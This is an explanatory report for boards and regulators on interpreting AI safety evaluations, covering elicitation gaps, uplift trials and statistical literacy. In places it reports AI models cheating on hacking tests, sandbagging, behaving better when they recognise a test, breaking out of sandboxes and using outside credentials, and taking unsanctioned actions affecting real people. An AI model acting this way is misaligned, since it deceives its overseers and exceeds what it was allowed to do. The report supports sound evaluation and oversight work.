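Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model was run with three scaffolds: one that repeatedly acted and looked at the result, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

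That 28-point gap is probably near the top of the plausible range. It leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, which may account for some of the difference. Because Starace subtracted the lowest of three scores from the highest, chance alone would produce some gap. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was only 6 points.

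By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two coding tools, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, did not clearly outperform METR's general-purpose scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, about what a coin toss would give. With GPT-5, Codex did so in only 14.5%. METR also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

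These results are compatible because METR had already worked on its scaffolds and started its tests with a budget several times larger than many published ones, which left less room for improvement. Starace notes that METR still treats its published time horizons as lower bounds. A reader should expect a large gap where testers used a default scaffold and a small budget, and a smaller one where they tried several alternatives until the score stopped changing.

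### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from the gap that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because further training or a new scaffold might succeed where the test failed. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do.

They think the problem is less severe when the danger is misuse, because testers then only have to outdo potential attackers. Testers can also have advantages such as fine-tuning or a version of the model that doesn't refuse, though a thief who steals the model gets the same advantages. If the danger is a model acting on its own, testers have to find the limit of what it can do, since it might use abilities that nobody managed to bring out.

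Even successes need checking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks. A score that includes successes gained by cheating may overstate what a model can do by legitimate means. In one case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. If the model had simply failed, a report could have recorded a score of zero, which would have looked reassuring.

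A positive control guards against that kind of mistake. The testers run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the null result is no evidence that the tested model lacks the ability. The null result is some evidence of this if the known model succeeds, because Kaur's likelihood ratio depends on how often the procedure finds the ability in models that have it.

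A null result is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the team has also tested its procedure on more controls, which are models known to have the ability. Suppose the team tests ten controls and finds the ability in all ten. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% (0.05^(1/10)). If the procedure never gives false alarms, a null result on the new model is then at most 26% as likely when the ability is present as when it is absent. A director who initially put the chance that the model has the ability at 50% would lower it to about 21%, or less if the detection rate is higher. With a single successful control, the detection rate could be as low as 5%, so the control shows little more than that the test can be passed.

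### Can training recover a hidden ability?

Ready-made controls are scarce for the most dangerous abilities, so researchers make their own. They take a model that can do a task and train it to fail unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know the ability is still there, they can measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging.

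The results are encouraging but uneven. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven password-locked models and found that fine-tuning was the most reliable of the methods that retrain a model. The paper's own method, which intervenes in a model's internal processing, did as well as fine-tuning across the eleven. On locked models that another team released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the lost performance in two versions of Mistral, but only 44% in a Gemma model.

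Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). On one locked Mistral model, a light form of fine-tuning raised accuracy to 39% on average and full fine-tuning to 28%, with large differences between runs. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 58%. A team that had tried only fine-tuning, the more expensive and technical-sounding method, would have missed much of the ability. A reader should therefore look for several methods in a report, including simple ones.

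Abilities that researchers hide in a model on purpose may also be easier to recover than those a model hides on its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that hid abilities and another tried to identify them. It found that training could bring out the hidden abilities, but cautions that a model which underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning might resist the same training. The exercise had only ten test models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate a detection rate. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning requires examples of success, which testers don't have for an attack that no human has invented.

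### How large should the safety margin be?

A company can allow for the remaining gap by requiring a test score well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and the company thinks an attacker might spend eight times its testing budget, which is three doublings. At 5.4 points per doubling, the attacker would gain about 16 points, so the model should score below about 4% in the test. The calculation is crude because the gain per doubling will differ between models and tasks, but a director can question each number in it.

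Barnett and Thiergart criticise a related idea, the "safety buffer". A company that uses a safety buffer tests for precursor abilities, which it expects to appear some time before the dangerous ones, and relies on that interval to prepare safeguards. The interval may be shorter than expected, or the dangerous ability may arrive together with its precursor. A better scaffold could also improve both abilities at once. The same objection applies to a margin for elicitation, because a jump from 5% to 71% would have exceeded almost any margin a company was likely to choose.

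In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and have outside experts review the justification. If it is inadequate, development should stop. They doubt that anyone can yet justify the assumption for models acting on their own, so the rule would be very strict in practice. But publication and review are useful even without the requirement to stop. No test can prove that an ability is absent, but a board deciding on a release can still learn a good deal from a null result if the report states the controls, the margin and the reasons for both.

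### When a model recognises a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that has it might hide an ability, which widens the elicitation gap, or behave better than usual, which makes the results of a conduct test too reassuring. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware of being tested and able to choose to behave better.

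A model can recognise a test without acting differently, so a board needs to know whether the recognition affected what the model did. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

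More trials won't solve this problem. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy once it infers it is being tested, every later result depends on that decision, which limits the evidence all the trials together can provide. Reading the transcripts may not reveal the problem either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions may also become less reliable, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties they depend on are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for signs of deception, argues that outside testers therefore need access to a model's internal workings.

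### What a non-specialist can check

If a report describes how elicitation was done, a reader can learn a lot about it without understanding the attack or the statistics. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight companies had published about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did this in connection with the EU code of practice, which requires state-of-the-art methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, and the other five didn't mention elicitation. OpenAI's system card listed several techniques without saying which evaluations had used each one.

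The budget is the easiest item to check. A report should give the limit on tokens, time or cost for each attempt, so that a director can compare it with what a serious attacker would spend. A limit of $10 per attempt would be hard to defend if the threat is a foreign intelligence service. It also matters how many attempts the model got, whether the score counts the first answer or the best of several, and whether the model learned which answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received that feedback and 9 when it didn't. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so a hacking test without feedback may underestimate the attacker.

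A reader can look in the report for the name of the scaffold, any alternatives the team tried, and whether the team tested a version of the model trained not to refuse. The report should also include the control model's name and its score on the same test with the same settings. If no control exists, as may happen when a new model is the most capable yet, the company should disclose that in the report and draw a weaker conclusion from a null result.

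The most informative check is whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and treat a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The standard is strict, since two late successes in 355 attempts are enough to fail it, and a curve may be flat because of a time limit or a poor scaffold. But a steep curve is hard to misread. The invented company's model scored 14% with 2 million tokens, and would have scored about 9% with 1 million. A director who saw both scores could have worked out that the 20% threshold was little more than one doubling away.

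## Do the companies' reports contain what a reader needs?

To check a safety claim, a director needs at least the number of trials, the number in which the harm occurred, and the threshold. Kaur looked for the first two in nine public documents from frontier AI developers. Only one result included exact figures for both. None included the information about related prompts that a reader would need to estimate the effective sample size. She calls the review preliminary, and at least one document dates from 2023, but the two counts are among the simplest statistics a report could contain.

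Reports on outside tests have the same problem. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. These accounts vary in form and content from one audit to the next, even at the same company, and some analyses have found that the quality of reporting has declined.

Academic researchers often leave out uncertainty too. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed scholarly work on bias in AI hiring tools, where commercial secrecy is less of an issue. Researchers gave no estimate of variability for 75% of the results, and only one of 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability. The omission seems to be partly a habit of the field, so a missing uncertainty estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a company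 is hiding a bad result.

Even a complete report may not show whether a score meets a safety threshold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published AI test results and shows how fully developers have reported them. The system does not assess whether a score is good enough, because that depends on how people will use the model and on local rules. It also misses results that nobody published or added to its records.

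### Four prompts in 328

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 is one of the more complete disclosures, but it lacks a number that can matter a great deal. The card reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so a director would want to know how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, the rate was 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%. If every response to those prompts was harmful, it was 20 in 1,640, or 1.2%. The card noted that the problem appeared in about half of the responses to one of the prompts, which narrows the range slightly. Reporting the total number of harmful responses would have given the exact rate.

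### Reading a percentage without its sample size

A reader can sometimes draw a firm conclusion without the sample size. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that has a deliberate weakness. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

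The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% almost certainly means nothing. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, more than seven times the difference. Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to make the margin of error smaller than the difference. If both models faced the same scenarios and their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would still need about 30,000. The drop from 39% is about 36 points, and even with only 100 scenarios per model, its margin of error would be about 10 points. A director can therefore accept that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this test, and ignore the comparison with Opus 5.5.

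The sample size matters to a director who wants to know how low the failure rate is. One failure in 32 scenarios and 31 failures in 1,000 both give a rate of 3.1%, but the interval runs from 0.6% to 16% with 32 scenarios and from 2.2% to 4.4% with 1,000.

Readers also need to know what the testers counted as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test with the same basic design, in which a model has a routine task and something that would help lies outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The 3.1% probably refers to something closer to that later misaligned behavior than to reaching outside. A board that heard "3%" might never learn that models left the sandbox several times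 as often. Both figures come from situations designed to tempt the model, so neither is an estimate of how often models escape in ordinary use.

Other results do come with their counts. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. The difference is 8.3 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 10.6, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. The test can't establish the more important point, how well either model finds unpublished flaws, because the models may have read about some of the known ones in training. On that point, Pogorelec relays Anthropic's statement that an unnamed security firm found every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the bugs Mythos 5.2 found. The interval for that fraction depends on the number of bugs, and would be 3% to 56% for one bug in six but 14% to 20%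 for 100 in 600.

One of the clearest disclosures followed a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%. The report also states that every run used the same hacking challenge, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, so readers can tell that the interval applies only to that challenge under those conditions.

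### What an executive summary leaves out

Many directors will read only the executive summary of a system card. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on election integrity as slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". The sentence includes neither the scores nor the margin, and readers could easily take it to mean "no change". That would be nearly right if the margin was half a point, but if it was 10 points, the new model could be much worse than the old one.

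The summary also reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards that would allow very serious misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was.

Very small percentages can be just as hard to interpret. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one type of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That means fewer than 100 cases in a million completions, but could mean nearly 10,000 in a hundred million. The company's monitoring found no sandbagging. With so many completions, sampling error is small. Almost all the uncertainty is about whether the monitor would recognise sandbagging, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

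cheema found a similar gap in the figures on evaluation awareness. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that an AI judge scored at 6 or more on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the signs of awareness were weak or had no connection to anything the model did. The share of transcripts in that range would show how many borderline cases the cut-off excludes. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a slightly different cut-off would give 45% or 80%.

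### The dispute over OpenAI's biology study

An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in, with and without AI help. These trials measure what matters most for misuse, but they are expensive and usually small because they need human volunteers.

In January 2024, OpenAI published one of the first studies of whether a language model helps people make biological weapons. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The participants answered questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, and graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, and that none of the effects was statistically significant.

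That last finding depended on the Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI applied because it had measured several outcomes, including completeness, originality and time taken. OpenAI acknowledged in its write-up that the biologists' improvement would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and so made no correction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that the correction was inappropriate and that the study was much more worrying than its headline.

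When a study tests many outcomes, the correction makes researchers less likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect. But it also makes real effects easier to miss, and in a safety study a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. OpenAI could have largely avoided the dispute by naming accuracy as the main outcome in advance. A director reading the study would learn more from the estimate and its interval than from whether the result was "significant", because groups of about 25 biologists were too small to rule out an important effect.

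### Can a small uplift trial clear a threshold?

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was smaller still, with eight to ten people in each group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The ratio of the averages, or uplift, was 2.53. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five or more would add significant risk.

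The figure of 2.53 appears to be below the lower limit, but the uncertainty depends on what "give or take 13" means. The table gives a rough 95% interval for each of the usual meanings, assuming nine people per group.

| If the 13 points are | The uplift could be between |
|---|---|
| The typical spread of individual scores | 1.8 and 3.6 times |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 and 4.4 times |
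| The standard error | 0.8 and 7.6 times |

On every reading, the interval includes the 2.8 limit, so the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable. On the last reading, it includes both no uplift and an uplift of more than five times. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group without the model. Its average is the denominator of the ratio and is low, so an error of a few points in it changes the ratio a lot. Anthropic did not treat 2.53 as a pass, and released Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A director who saw only "2.53, limit 2.8" would have found that decision hard to understand.

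Even a fairly large trial can give an imprecise result when success is rare. The research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and published the results in early 2026. Participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The headline result was no significant difference. But these percentages represent only about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. The interval on the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, so the data are compatible with a success rate nearly twice as high with AI.

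The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. For example, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The two trials do not really conflict, because Anthropic tested written plans over two days, while Active Site tested practical work over eight weeks, where AI may help less. A report on either trial should state which ability was tested.

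Anthropic's more recent biology exercise relied partly on participants' own opinions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card as saying that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another stated that they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The interval for 13 of 16 is 57% to 93%, but even a narrow interval would leave the evidence weak, because people are poor judges of what they would have done without help. Some participants also worked in teams, so their opinions are unlikely to be independent. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This is also a guess about something that a control group could have measured.

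Other evidence from the exercise was more reassuring. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described persistent failures of judgement by the model. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but objected that readers could not tell what higher number would have reached it. A director cannot tell whether 15 days is close to the limit unless the company states the limit in the same units.

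### When staff opinion is the evidence

Some thresholds have no adequate test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

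The threshold concerns what the model can do, not how many employees think it can do it. If the 16 were a random sample, the exact version of the rule of three would put the share of all staff who disagreed at no more than 17%, but that figure would not measure the model's capability. The 16 also use the same tools, work on similar problems and talk to one another, so they could all be wrong for the same reason, and they know what their answer implies for the launch.

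Still, staff who have used a model every day for weeks know things about it that no benchmark would reveal, and it would be foolish to ignore them. But their estimates can be imprecise. When Anthropic asked in the same survey how much the model raised their productivity, the answers ran from 30% to 700%. If these respondents nevertheless agree that the model can't replace a colleague, that may be mainly because replacing a colleague is such a high bar. A report should therefore include the exact question, how the company chose the respondents, and the full spread of answers.

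Outside evaluators also use evidence of this kind. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly, and on a questionnaire and a researcher interview at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes similar judgements throughout, and its section headings describe various dangers as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can't combine these phrases into an overall risk without deciding what probability each one stands for.

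### Time horizons with very wide intervals

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it calculates for a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to get an interval for the estimate.

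METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR called the estimate extremely noisy for this reason.

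Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon longer than a 40-hour working week. A chart of the estimates would show Opus 4.6 well below that threshold, but 40 hours is comfortably inside its interval. METR deserves credit for publishing the interval, but people who repeat the result often leave it out. The interval is also too wide to show how much longer the newer model's horizon was, even though both models attempted many of the same tasks. An upward trend across many models is easier to establish than any one model's horizon.

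METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but by June 2026 these tasks no longer gave one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based that conclusion partly on its knowledge of earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well have been right, but a reader should treat it as an expert's opinion and not as the result of the 38 tasks.

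### Who has to prove what?

One sign Anthropic watches for is whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, released a few days later, had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz objected to that decision, citing METR's figure.

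The data are compatible with a speed-up above or below 2, so further calculation won't settle whether the threshold was crossed. An estimate of 1.9 that might be 3 is not enough for the company to show that the speed-up is below 2, or for critics to show that it is above 2. The outcome depends on which side has to prove its case, and a threshold written as "a doubling" doesn't specify which. According to its August Risk Report, Anthropic had also revised this threshold shortly before. The change may have been an improvement, but a director would want to see the result against the old version too.

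### What companies have reason to withhold

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. A full account of a biology test could show an attacker which steps are difficult and how a model helped with them. Test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Companies also want to protect methods that competitors could copy.

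These reasons for withholding information apply to the prompts, the transcripts, the correct answers and some details of elicitation, but not to the number of trials, failures or prompt families, the interval or the token budget. An attacker learns nothing about the prompts from "four of 328 prompts, five responses each". Kaur points out that a company can calculate calibrated limits on the harm rate from the data it already has when it runs the evaluation.

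A table of how often each type of jailbreak succeeds would show attackers where to concentrate their efforts, so a company could reasonably publish only the total. But that doesn't justify withholding the table from directors, who owe the company a duty of confidentiality, or from a regulator, which can receive material in confidence. The public card should be the minimum they receive.

The score of a positive control is rarely sensitive information either, because a company could publish it without describing the ability or the procedure. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such control models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the ability in them.

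## How well do people in such positions understand statistics?

No published study appears to have tested whether company directors, auditors or government officials can interpret the results of AI safety evaluations. Several organisations assume that many of them would struggle, but the documents cited here do not test this. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the premise that many policymakers are unclear about how evaluations work. *Evaluation Cards* was designed with a regulator in mind who may not be a technical expert and mainly wants to know whether to trust a result. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) argues that regulators need statistical capacity, because a single accuracy figure with no measure of uncertainty can mislead them.

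The best available evidence comes from tests of doctors, judges, members of parliament and development officials, who, like directors and regulators, have to act on statistics that somebody else has calculated. Most of the tests gave people a few minutes alone with a question. A director can ask a specialist for help, so the results may be too pessimistic. But directors and officials are often short of time. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a speaker from the research organisation RAND guesses that a policymaker might have a minute to read a one-page summary.

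### What does a 95% interval mean?

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 476 students of psychology in the Netherlands six statements about an experiment in which a professor reports a 95% confidence interval for the mean, from 0.1 to 0.4. Of the researchers, 59% accepted the statement that the true mean has a 95% chance of being in that range. According to textbooks, this doesn't follow from the reported interval, because the 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true mean if the experiment were repeated many times.

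All six statements were false, but the researchers accepted 3.45 of them on average, and only 3% rejected all six. First-year students who had never taken a course in statistical inference accepted an average of 3.51. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have accepted three on average.

The survey probably exaggerates the problem. One of the six statements was that we can be "95% confident" that the mean lies in the range, which is very close to the wording in many textbooks. Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents might have interpreted the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) rejected that defence in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*.

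The dispute matters little for a board. If a model succeeds in 14 of 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 8.5% to 22.1%. A director who believes there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies in that range will usually reach the same decision as a statistician, provided the test is the main evidence. The belief becomes misleading when other evidence is strong. If an almost identical model had succeeded in only 5% of 4,000 attempts, the new model's true rate would probably be near the bottom of the interval or below it.

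Confusing 95% confidence intervals with standard error bars can change a decision. Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a chart until two averages were just significantly different (*Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, 2005). At that point, for large, independent groups with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals should overlap by almost 30% of their length, while bars of one standard error should have a gap between them. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers did not adequately distinguish between the two kinds of bar.

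Suppose an old model succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts and a new one in 20. The difference is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10, so the new model could be slightly less capable than the old one. Bars of one standard error would run from 8.8% to 15.2% for the old model and from 16% to 24% for the new one. Because these bars don't overlap, a director who took them for 95% intervals would conclude that the new model is more capable. Many AI developers publish such bars, so directors are likely to encounter this problem.

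### Treating "not significant" as "no difference"

A more dangerous habit is to treat a result that is not statistically significant as proof that there is no effect. An earlier review led by Hoekstra found this mistake in more than half of the published articles it examined. Hoekstra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fidler and Loftus in which about 30% of students took a confidence interval that included zero to mean "no effect". If the interval for a change in a model's hacking success included both zero and a large increase, a director who made the same mistake could overlook the possible increase.

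*Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (McShane and Gal, 2016) examined whether expertise prevents the error. It surveyed leading academics, including some who had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one question, two groups of cancer patients received different treatments and lived for an average of 8.2 and 7.5 months after diagnosis. Respondents had to say which group had lived longer on average, considering only the patients in the study. The two averages were enough to answer this, but some respondents also read that the p-value was 0.27, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 27% of the time if the treatments were equally good. Many of them declined to say that the first group had lived longer.

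McShane and Gal think statistical training may be partly responsible, because courses and journals emphasize significance tests so much that researchers may learn to see evidence as either present or absent rather than as a matter of degree. *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (McShane and Gal, 2017) reports the same tendency among statisticians. A conventional statistics course might therefore do little for a board committee, and could even teach its members the habit. The 2016 results are somewhat encouraging, because respondents made the error less often when they had to choose a treatment than when they only had to describe the evidence, and directors also have to make choices.

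### Do officials notice how precise a study is?

The economists Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested officials more directly in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, which reports experiments with 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these.

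Each participant estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then revised their estimates after seeing invented results from two further studies, shown with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Results with wide intervals are less informative, so they should change the estimates less.

Participants paid too little attention to the width of the studies' confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, a participant's own 95% range for the effect would be 2.2 percentage points wide, although the evidence justified 3.2. Participants also changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. The government officials started out more certain than the researchers, even though they reported knowing less about the programmes.

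None of the three groups was clearly worse than the others at using the new results, but a sample with only about 80 officials could easily miss a moderate difference. The estimates of how much people neglected the intervals were also imprecise and changed depending on which answers were included.

Participants also took some account of uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, they divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the economists would carry out one participant's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for the cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to them.

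A follow-up experiment with 877 people recruited online suggests that intervals themselves are part of the problem. Participants bid tokens for the results of studies that varied in precision. Correct bids would have been about eight times as high for the most precise result as for the least precise, but participants bid only 1.3 times as much. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval based on the same data, although the two contain the same information. Their bids were somewhat more sensible when they saw sample sizes instead.

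The evidence from Brazil is more favourable to politicians. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could trade them for the results of studies of early-childhood programmes. There were four studies, each with between 123 and 4,667 children. On average, officials gave up 45 tickets for one result. They gave up about 9% more tickets for the large studies than for the small ones, and changed their beliefs more when they saw the large studies' results. Of the officials who preferred large studies, 59% chose statistical precision as a reason.

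The mayors also acted on what they learned. In a second experiment, the economists invited randomly selected mayors to a 45-minute talk about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. When the economists checked 15 to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors hadn't been invited were using such letters. Attending the talk raised the probability that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points. Some of this effect may have come from hearing the idea recommended rather than from the evidence for it.

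But the officials still reacted too weakly to sample size. One study had 10.9 times as many children as another from a country of similar income. If sample size is all that affects precision, the officials should have given the larger study 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior opinion, but they gave it 1.8 times as much. A director who reacted in the same way would find a test with 1,090 attempts less than twice as persuasive as one with 100.

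Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little. They did not find the bias towards good news that Vivalt and Coville reported, so it is uncertain whether directors hoping to release a model would have it. About 28% of officials didn't change their beliefs, although some may have rounded a small change to zero. The economists also displayed the sample size prominently beside each study, which made the experiment easier in that respect than reading a system card.

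### Doctors, judges and members of parliament

People can understand a statistic and still fail to notice that it measures the wrong thing. In *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) gave 412 American primary care doctors evidence about imaginary screening tests. The share who would definitely have recommended a test was 69% when they read that it raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, but only 23% when they read that it reduced deaths from the cancer from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people.

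Only the second result shows a benefit. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so it can improve without anyone living longer. For example, a patient who will die of a cancer at 70 whatever the treatment counts as a five-year survivor if screening finds the cancer at 60, but not if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67. Forty-seven percent of the doctors also thought that finding more cancers in screened people proved that screening saved lives.

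Judges in the United States have a task closer to a regulator's. In 1993, the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, the error rate of an expert's method before admitting the evidence, and many states adopted similar rules. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 400 state trial judges about these criteria. Most judges supported their role in screening expert evidence, but only 4% showed a clear understanding of what an error rate is. The researchers were looking for a clear explanation, so some of the other judges may have understood more than they expressed. Even so, most of them probably could not have questioned an expert closely about an error rate.

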